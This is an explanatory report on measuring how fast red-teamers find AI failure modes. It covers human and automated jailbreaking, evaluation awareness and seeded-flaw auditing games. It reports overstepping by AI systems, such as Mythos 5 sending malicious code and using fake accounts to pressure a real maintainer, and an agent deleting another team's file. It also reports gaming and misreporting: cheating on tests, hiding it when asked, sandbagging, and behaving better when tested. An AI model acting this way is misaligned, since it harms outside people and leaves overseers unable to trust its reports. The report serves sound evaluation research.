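| No bonus, no assistant | 57 seconds | 0.63% | 3.2 hours |
| Bonus, no assistant | 62 seconds | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| Bonus, suggested questions | 64 seconds | 6.30% | 21 minutes |
| Bonus, suggested questions and answers | 44 seconds | 9.46% | 11 minutes |

Among workers who could earn the bonus, the best assistant cut the time per success to about a seventh. Redwood's search tool, by comparison, nearly halved it. If a developer gave testers the best assistant between one model and the next, the new model would have to be about seven times as hard to fool for the testers to take as long as before.

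These figures include repeats, and an assistant that learned from past successes may lead people back to known weaknesses, so the discovery rate may have risen less than the fooling rate. The software had also taken over much of the search from the workers, because it tried questions on the target model before suggesting them.

Even the rate without an assistant, 1.86%, is hard to compare with earlier work. In a previous experiment by some of the same researchers, people fooled an older model with 8.8% of their questions. Bartolo and colleagues think the drop reflects both a stronger model and stricter checking, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

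### Instructions

The instructions testers receive can also change the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions were a single line and others were several hundred words long. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

To isolate the effect of instructions, the researchers used the same AI attacker throughout. They adapted instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, gave each version to the attacker, and ran the resulting attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. When the instructions defined harm explicitly, 15.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 18.7% when they did not.

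If the examples caused the whole difference, a developer who left them out of the next round's instructions would see the success rate fall by a third even if the model hadn't changed. But none of the five original exercises was run both with and without examples, and they differed in other ways that may explain part of the gap.

The evidence is stronger for the type of risk named in the instructions, because Feffer and colleagues varied it deliberately. Changing the risk typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model typically changed them by a factor of 1.31. Increases of that size would raise a 16% success rate to about 19% and 20%, respectively. Both estimates are rough because they come from only three types of risk and five models. It is also unclear whether people respond to instructions as strongly as an AI attacker does.

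### People and automated search

On Crucible, people who used automation on a challenge eventually solved it in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand. On some creative challenges, successful manual attempts were often about five times as fast as automated ones. Only about 5% of cases involved automation.

This was not a controlled comparison. People who write programs to attack a model are probably more skilled and persistent than those who don't, and someone who gave up after a few tries by hand counted against the manual approach. Mulla and colleagues also put people who mixed the two approaches in the automated group. These people solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation.

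Wei and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, in which each method had the same number of queries. The automated system found 47 vulnerabilities, and the three human experts found 12. The experts found none involving misleading chains of reasoning, one of the six categories.

The automated search also slowed down. With a limit of 1,000 attack prompts, it found 47 vulnerabilities. Doubling the limit raised the total to 49, and removing it raised the total to 52. If the longer search found everything the shorter one had, its second thousand prompts produced only two new vulnerabilities, a 96% drop in the discovery rate. The rate fell even though the model was the same and the searcher could not get tired or bored.

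*The Attacker Moves Second* points out that an attempt takes far more effort for a person than for a program. The ranking of people and programs can therefore depend on whether effort is measured in attempts or hours. Suppose that a person makes 20 attempts an hour and finds a new failure mode every ten hours, while a program makes 10,000 attempts an hour and finds two new failure modes in that time. The person finds five per thousand attempts and the program finds 0.2, so the person is 25 times as productive per attempt, but the program is 20 times as productive per hour.

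People and programs also find different failures. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), automated searches discover effective inputs that are too unnatural for people to think of. People have invented strategies that automated systems did not come up with on their own, and many of those strategies also worked on other models. A developer who switches from one kind of search to the other may therefore see a burst of new failures in a model that has not changed.

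Upgrading an automated attacker can have a similar effect. When Feffer and colleagues replaced their small attacking model with a leading commercial one, success rates rose against the same five targets. A series of automated tests therefore needs the same attacker throughout, or at least some tests with both the old and new attackers.

#### What is left for people to find

Once AI does much of the searching, the human discovery rate depends partly on what the AI has already found. Suppose people would find 20 failure modes in 100 hours, but the developer first runs an automated search that finds 15 of them. If the testers count only new failure modes, they will report about five, or a few more if they use the time saved to look elsewhere. The human discovery rate falls by up to 75%, even if the developer has fixed none of the 15.

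When people use AI themselves, their discovery rate may rise instead, and their work becomes hard to separate from the AI's. Most of those who reported flaws in curl in 2026 seem to have used AI. An hour of a tester's time can now include thousands of automated attempts, so discoveries per hour in 2026 are not comparable with those in 2022.

A developer could still ask some testers to work without AI. Their discovery rate would help show how easily an unaided person can make the model fail, but it would be a poor guide to what an attacker with an automated search could find.

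## Can the discovery rate track alignment as well as capability?

A model that miscounts the steaming mugs in a photograph probably cannot do better, so its mistake is a failure of *competence*. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was a failure of *alignment*, because the model could have told users it was doing a sum but presented it as a web search. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people set. Capability tests measure what models can do, while alignment tests have to establish whether models will misbehave, according to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*.

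A falling discovery rate is weaker evidence of better alignment than of better capability. People can easily check whether a model has miscounted a set of mugs, and it will usually make that mistake as often in a test as anywhere else. An alignment failure can look like good work, disappear when the model recognises a test, or go unnoticed for months.

### When the model knows better

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts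 to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI then tested whether the model had simply misunderstood its situation. They restarted the task from just before the attack, with simulated tools in place of the real internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

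A tester who only asked questions would have recorded that the model understood the rules, because the failure appeared only when the model had a task to finish.

The two kinds of failure are not always easy to tell apart. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human developers use such files too. Bad arguments like this could be a sign of incompetence, but Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, and all the clearly invalid ones supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of completing the task.

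They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
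| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to attack. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have found one. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They treat the models' stated reasons as only indicative, since many runs contained a mixture of reasons.

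A model can have a low count of alignment failures because it lacks the ability to take harmful actions. As a model becomes more capable, it usually has fewer competence failures, but it can have more alignment failures because it can take more harmful actions.

### Failures that look like successes

Reviewers can report only the failures they recognise, and training can make failures harder to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with the kind of imperfect reward that developers use in place of careful human judgement. People then had a few minutes to judge each result. Training did not make the models more accurate, but the share of wrong results that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

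If reviewers had been catching 60 of every 100 wrong answers, a 24-point rise in the share they miss would leave them catching 36. They would find 40% fewer failures, even though the model failed just as often. Rest breaks might help a tired reviewer, but they would not make wrong answers less persuasive.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The training did not improve the explanations that came with the answers, so people generally found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure". The same kind of review can therefore overstate progress in one model and miss it in another.

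The models in that experiment are old, but people still miss failures in the work of much stronger ones. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), by Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode, describes cheating on cybersecurity tests and compares two earlier audits with a new one. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it examined, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. When Dreadnode's researchers audited each run individually, they found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under ordinary instructions. Models had searched the internet for published solutions or read files that contained the answer.

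The gap between 3.4% and 37.1% does not measure how much the earlier reviewers missed, because the models and tasks differed and newer models may cheat more. But NIST warned that its figures included only the cases its review tool detected, and that it could have missed others.

Dreadnode's researchers also tried telling the models not to cheat. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test. An auditor who checked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

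The models' own accounts are an unreliable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI describes its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

Detailed logs make failures easier to recognize. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the independent evaluator METR, includes 25 incidents in which an agent overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In five incidents, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

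That conclusion depends on how the monitor interprets the log. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic judged that its own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions seem justified. A person or program reviewing a log may therefore record no failure if the model's excuse is plausible.

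### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models use it to appear safer than they are, or to deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Deliberately doing badly is a failure of alignment that looks like a failure of competence.

Measurements of test awareness depend heavily on the method. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs across AISI's 100 scenarios. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the gap suggests that written reasoning can miss much of a model's awareness. Anthropic's newer models showed much more awareness by both measures.

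Anthropic also looks for awareness in its models' internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's figures for the share of test transcripts in which awareness appeared to shape a choice:

| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

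Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested usually makes models behave better. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about tests at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) said that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues read their models' reasoning and found that suspecting an alignment test generally led a model not to attack.

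Testers will then find fewer failures in a more aware model, even if it behaves no better when it believes nobody is testing it. To see how large the effect could be, suppose awareness prevents every failure in the transcripts where it affects a choice and changes nothing in the others. As the share of transcripts it affects rises from 32% to 43%, the share in which failures can still appear falls from 68% to 57%. Testers would find about 16% fewer failures even if the model behaved the same when unaware.

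Awareness can also inflate the count. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. Believing that a target is simulated is different from suspecting that one's conduct is being tested, and the two beliefs may change a model's behaviour in opposite directions.

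#### Did the newer models improve?

The strongest evidence of improvement is the drop in attacks after Mythos 5. In the same scenarios, Anthropic's newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. A change in the tasks or in the tester's favourite tricks can't easily explain so large a drop.

Test awareness could explain the lower attack rate only if the newer models recognised the test almost every time. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises the test and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did overall. If it recognised the test in 80% of runs, it would still attack in 12%. To attack in only 1%, it would have to recognise the test in more than 98% of runs.

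Recognition could be that high, especially if models do not always write down their suspicions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the better behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the better behaviour to better alignment. The arithmetic suggests at least some real improvement unless awareness was nearly universal, but it cannot show how the newer models would act if nothing hinted at a test.

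The same problem affects a discovery curve. Human red-teamers often write strange or extreme requests, which may reveal to a model that it is being tested. If each new model recognises such requests more often and holds back when it does, testers will find fewer failures. More hours of the same testing will not help them tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when it thinks it is being observed.

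### Failures that surface late

Users see a model's wrong answers immediately, though they may not recognise them as wrong, but a model's action on someone else's website may appear only in a log that nobody has read. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's coverage in October, so a chart of known failures drawn in August would have omitted it.

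Another case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had given the models access. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts in which the models had internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while preparing material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

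Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, so the seven-month delay came from where and when people looked. The company considers incidents like these unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Some failures take time to occur. Anthropic reviewed the alignment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. A day was too short to test the long, networked tasks that most worried Anthropic.

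Delays make the newest models look better than they are. Imagine that a developer releases a model every three months, and that each has 16 alignment failure modes. In every three-month period, people find half of those that remain. Three months after the fourth release, the count looks like this:

| Model | Months since release | Failure modes found so far | Found in its first three months |
|---|---|---|---|
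| First | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Second | 9 | 14 | 8 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Fourth | 3 | 8 | 8 |

The fourth model appears from the totals to have about half as many failure modes as the first, although all four are equally faulty. Comparing the models at the same age corrects this error, provided that people search equally well throughout.

People may look harder for failures after an embarrassing incident. AISI's incident began on 26 July (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1633*), and AISI detected it on 28 July (Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*). iTnews reports that AISI then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. If detection gets faster between two models, the newer one will have more known failures at the same age even if it is no worse.

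Anthropic widened its search far more after finding the January incident, scanning about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is useful evidence that severe incidents of this kind were rare in the transcripts, but it would be stronger with more known cases to check the search against. A search that detected each such incident only half the time would still have found all four about 6% of the time. Reviewers had also already recognised these four incidents, so finding them again is only weak evidence that the search can spot an unfamiliar kind of failure. Planting flaws for auditors to find would provide a larger check.

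### Cheating that is easy to recognise

Some alignment failures are much easier to count than others. When an agent copies an answer file or alters the program that scores its work, a reviewer with the log can often establish what happened without guessing at the model's intentions. Some attempts also set off alarms. AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible task, then learned from a security alert that the model had run code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

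Gray Swan measures this kind of failure directly with a test of *reward hacking*, or cheating to complete a task. The company keeps the test's 25 scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

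The December 2026 results vary widely between models. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
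| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These failure rates do not measure how many ways of cheating each model has. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which it cheats a fifth of the time or from rare cheating in many scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average is above 60%, so it must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25.

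A fixed test of this kind helps to interpret a discovery rate. If a new model cheats less in the fixed scenarios but testers still discover new ways it cheats at the same rate as before, the developer has probably removed familiar cheats without doing much to reduce the model's tendency to cheat. If both rates fall while the testers' skill and methods stay the same, a broader improvement becomes more likely. However, evaluation awareness could also lower both rates, so a fall in both is not conclusive.

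In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded. This break rate is a fooling rate, and it covers different failures from Gray Swan's cheating rates, so the two do not yet provide the paired comparison. Someone would have to group the breaks by cause to count the new ones, and run a similar open search for cheating.

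Cheating on small tasks may also warn of worse behaviour. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports this argument in connection with Gray Swan's results. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. If that link holds widely, easily recognised failures can provide some information about ones that are harder to see. But training a model specifically not to cheat in familiar tests might weaken the link, lowering the cheating rate while leaving the more serious problems in place.

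An agent's surroundings can also change how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testers who examine one agent at a time could find very little cheating in a model that cheats often in a team.

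## How should a discovery rate be measured and reported?

Testers can prevent or measure most of the distortions described so far if they plan for them before the search begins. The table lists eight steps and the problem each addresses.

| Step | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Define a failure mode and a minimum severity in advance | Standards that drift, and categories that become broader or narrower |
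| Test an unchanged reference model alongside the new one | Changes in the testers' skill, tools, pay or motivation |
| Assign testers to models at random, without telling them which is which | Better testers on one model, or testers who expect the new model to be harder |
| Record active hours, attempts, tools and experience | A drop in effort that looks like a drop in failures |
| Log every repeat of a known failure mode | A count that gives no clue to how much remains |
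| Keep unsuccessful searches in the data, as censored searches | Averages based only on the searches that succeeded |
| Bring in new testers late in the search | A team that has run out of ideas |
| Have other people confirm each find | Mistaken reports and disputes about the right answer |

### Deciding what counts

Under AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and against which attackers. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that testing against clear product safety specifications should take priority over testing against abstract ethical principles. People will agree more often on whether an agent deleted files outside its project folder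 than on whether it behaved responsibly.

A severity threshold matters because a simple count of jailbreaks gives equal weight to successful attacks that can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of advanced science questions. When Cunningham and colleagues asked the questions through two jailbreaks that break up the request and disguise the answer, it scored 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

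The same people should sort both models' failures in one batch, without knowing which model produced which, to keep the categories consistent. If the judge has to change between rounds, Gong and colleagues advise scoring the same saved outputs with both the old and new judges. If the old judge marks 100 of those outputs as failures and the new judge marks 80, the change of judge alone could reduce the count by about a fifth.

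### Running the search

The natural reference model is the previous release, kept unchanged. Testers should start with an empty list of failure modes for each model and ideally be new to both. Otherwise they may report failures they remember from the old model.

Random assignment, which Redwood used in its 14-day attack on four classifiers, is easy to arrange. Keeping testers from knowing which model they are attacking is harder, because models have recognisable styles. A developer can ask testers at the end to guess the model. If far more than half guess correctly, their expectations may have affected how hard they tried.

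The record of effort should include the name and version of every tool. Talokar and colleagues ran two automated attackers against the same model, Qwen3-Next, and allowed each up to five strategies per task. The model's score for how fully it carried out harmful tasks was 67.8 with one attacker and 27.0 with the other. If the record included only the number of strategies, these results would look like they came from two very different models.

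### Planting failures on purpose

A *seeded failure* is a flaw that someone plants in a model to see whether testers find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposed *auditing games*, which use seeded failures. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how people or programs score its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of them found it.

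Four teams can give only a rough idea of how reliable such searches are. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the success rate. The same people can't play again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

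Another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours, and that kind of result can correct a count. Suppose that the same search also finds 28 real failure modes. If it finds real flaws as easily as planted ones, those 28 are about 70% of the total, so there are about

28 / 0.7 = 40

modes, and the search missed 12. This is capture–recapture with the list of planted flaws in place of the first team's list. But with only ten planted flaws, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, which puts the total between 30 and 80.

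#### The choice of flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to have each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to one country. Half of the models learned from documents describing the behaviour, and the other half from example conversations. All were also trained not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. An AI auditor with various sets of tools then investigated each model and could name ten suspected behaviours. Its average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group (documents and the weaker method) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and the stronger method). If a search found 28 real failure modes, there would be about 55 in total at the first rate and about 126 at the second.

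Some behaviours were also harder to find than others. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor identified, in 60 of 64 runs, a model that withheld information to protect animals, but it identified one that agreed with users' mistakes in only 17. When the auditor could also read reports from another automated tester, it identified the first model in 37 runs and the second in 41. A developer who adds a tool may therefore find more of one kind of failure and fewer of another.

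This matters if the planted flaws have a different mix of easy and hard than the real ones. Suppose half of the planted flaws are as easy to find as the first of these behaviours and half are as hard to find as the second, so that testers find about 60% overall. If the model has 10 easy failure modes and 30 hard ones, testers would find about 17 of them, and dividing by 60% would give an estimate of 29 instead of the true 40. Correcting the counts of easy and hard finds separately would avoid this error, if testers could tell which were which.

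#### Finding evidence and reporting it

Researchers at Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless versions (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

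On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three. It had provoked sabotage in the other two and nearly always recorded this in its notes on individual conversations, but it left the evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A simple count of missed flaws would not have shown that the agent's reporting had failed rather than its search. Developers can test reviewers separately by inserting known failures into a set of logs, which removes the need to provoke new ones.

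Harmless models are an important part of such a game, because without them a team could get a perfect score by accusing every model. Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave a team five models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Some concealed their abilities, while others had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly and had wrongly accused all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

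#### Planted and real flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones because narrow training tends to change a small part of a model in ways researchers can detect. Treutlein and colleagues point out that their saboteur models acted openly, sometimes revealed their goal in their private reasoning, and also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. A model that noticed the audit and behaved well during it would be harder to catch. If testers are only half as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, the 28 failure modes found in the earlier example imply a total of 80 rather than 40.

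The bias can also go the other way. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without writing out a plan. A model that developed this strategy on its own might leave more evidence.

Seeded failures are more dependable for tracking testers over time. If one team finds 14 of 20 seeded failures and a later team finds 7 of the same 20, the later team is probably worse at searching, even if neither result gives the right total for real failures. This comparison works only if the later team hasn't heard about the seeded failures from the earlier one.

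### A campaign from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new AI agent oversteps its instructions in fewer ways than the previous one. Before testing, the developer defines a failure as an action outside the user's permission that would take at least an hour to undo. In January, ten testers spend 200 active hours on the old model. In July, the new model is ready, but most of the January testers have left.

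The developer hires 20 new people and randomly assigns ten to each model, without telling them which model they have. Both groups start with an empty list and work for 200 active hours. Other people confirm and sort the failures, again without knowing which model produced them. They also re-sort the January failures by the same rules.

| | Old model, January | Old model, July | New model, July |
|---|---|---|---|
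| Active hours | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Confirmed failure modes | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Failure modes per 100 hours | 30 | 15 | 10 |

Comparing January's old model with July's new one suggests a threefold improvement, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 5.0. But the July testers found only half as many failure modes in the old model as the January testers had, and that model had not changed. The corrected ratio is therefore

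(60 / 20) / (60 / 30) = 30 / 20 = 1.5.

The January count cancels out. It shows that the testers slowed down, but the estimate of improvement comes entirely from July. To get an approximate 95% interval, divide and multiply the ratio by

e^(1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/20)) ≈ 1.76,

which gives a range from 0.85 to 2.6. The new model may have far fewer findable failure modes than the old one, or slightly more.

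If the old model's true discovery rate is 1.5 times the new one's, the developer would need about 120 finds in the old model and 80 in the new one to have an 80% chance of an interval that excludes "no improvement". Discovery slows during a search, so the developer should get these finds by adding teams that each start with an empty list, rather than by giving the same testers more hours.

The interval is too narrow if one tester made many of the finds. The developer should then calculate it from the variation between testers.

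#### What the reference model cannot correct

A reference model reveals changes in the testers, but the new model's failures may also be harder to notice, for example because it explains its actions more persuasively or recognises more of the tests. Suppose the developer also planted the same ten flaws in copies of both models, and the July testers found six in the old model and four in the new one. The estimated total would be 30/0.6 = 50 failures for the old model and 20/0.4 = 50 for the new one, which would mean no improvement. With so few planted flaws, though, the interval for the ratio of the totals runs from about 0.3 to 2.9. The result would suggest that the first correction might be incomplete, but the developer would need many more planted flaws to know.

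#### Reporting the risk separately

The campaign has not measured the agent's failure rate in ordinary use. Gong and colleagues advise reporting changes in risk separately from the yield of a search. They also ask evaluators to state the tasks, the number of opportunities to fail and the uncertainty for each measure of risk.

In this example, the developer also gives both models the same 10,000 ordinary requests and has people check the results. The old model oversteps its instructions 120 times (1.2%) and the new one 60 times (0.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the old rate to the new one runs from about 1.5 to 2.7. The developer can report that the failure rate in ordinary use has roughly halved, but it remains unclear whether there are fewer failure modes for testers to find. If people use the agent twice as much, they will still meet about as many failures as before.

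Confirmed finds can also go into a fixed test for later versions, but adding them changes what the score means. Suppose a model fails five of 100 test cases, and testers then add 20 new cases that it also fails. Its failure rate rises from 5% to 21%, though the model hasn't changed. The developer should keep reporting the result on the original 100 cases and run the expanded test on saved copies of older models.

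### When to stop

When finds come at random, some gaps between them will be long even if the rate never falls, so a long gap may not be a good reason to stop testing. Suppose that testers find a new failure mode every four hours on average and plan to stop after 12 hours without one. The chance of a gap that long after any given find is e^(−3), or about 5%. But each find starts a new wait that could last 12 hours, so the testers will stop after about 76 hours on average, even if the model has an endless supply of failure modes.

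It is safer to set the number of testing hours in advance, or to set a few dates for checking the results and allow for the repeated checks in the calculation. The rule should also state what result would be good enough. For example, a developer might require the upper limit on the missing mass to be below 0.1%. By the limit of 3.7/*n* given earlier, that takes at least 3,700 independent attempts, even if every failure mode found has appeared at least twice. The developer could also require that new testers find nothing severe in a set number of hours at the end of testing.

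A stopping rule for one search should not end testing altogether. AISI advises developers to reassess safeguards regularly after release, because people keep inventing jailbreaks.

### From attacker hours to a release decision

A discovery rate can't determine how much risk a developer should accept. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes linking safeguard tests to risk thresholds so that developers can make release decisions more openly. One way to do this is with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's lack of a dangerous ability from those based on controls around a capable model. Search times matter mainly for safety cases based on controls.

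AISI worked with outside researchers on an example, which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out in detail. It concerns novices with less than $30,000 who want an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm. A developer would estimate the risk as follows:

1. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need the assistant to answer.
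2. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer plots the number they obtain against the hours each of them spends evading the safeguards.
3. The developer combines and extends these curves, and adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans.
4. Experts estimate how long attackers would be willing to persist, how likely they would be to succeed and how much harm a success would do.
5. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant and compares the rest with a threshold set in advance.

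Let *r* be the number of requests an attacker has had answered, *Q* the number made per day, and *E*(*r*) the days spent evading safeguards to get those answers. The progress that takes *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model takes

*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

days with a protected one. Suppose that a project needs 300 answers at ten a day, and that half of the remaining attackers give up every 30 days. Safeguards that add 30 days would then halve the number who finish. Safeguards that add 60 days would reduce it to a quarter.

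The calculation needs the whole curve, because the time to the first success can be misleading. If an attacker's project needs 300 answers and a universal jailbreak takes 7 hours to find, the safeguards add only those 7 hours. If there is no universal jailbreak but each answer takes 10 minutes of evasion, the safeguards add 50 hours. The second set of safeguards first fails after 10 minutes rather than 7 hours, but it delays the attacker about seven times as long.

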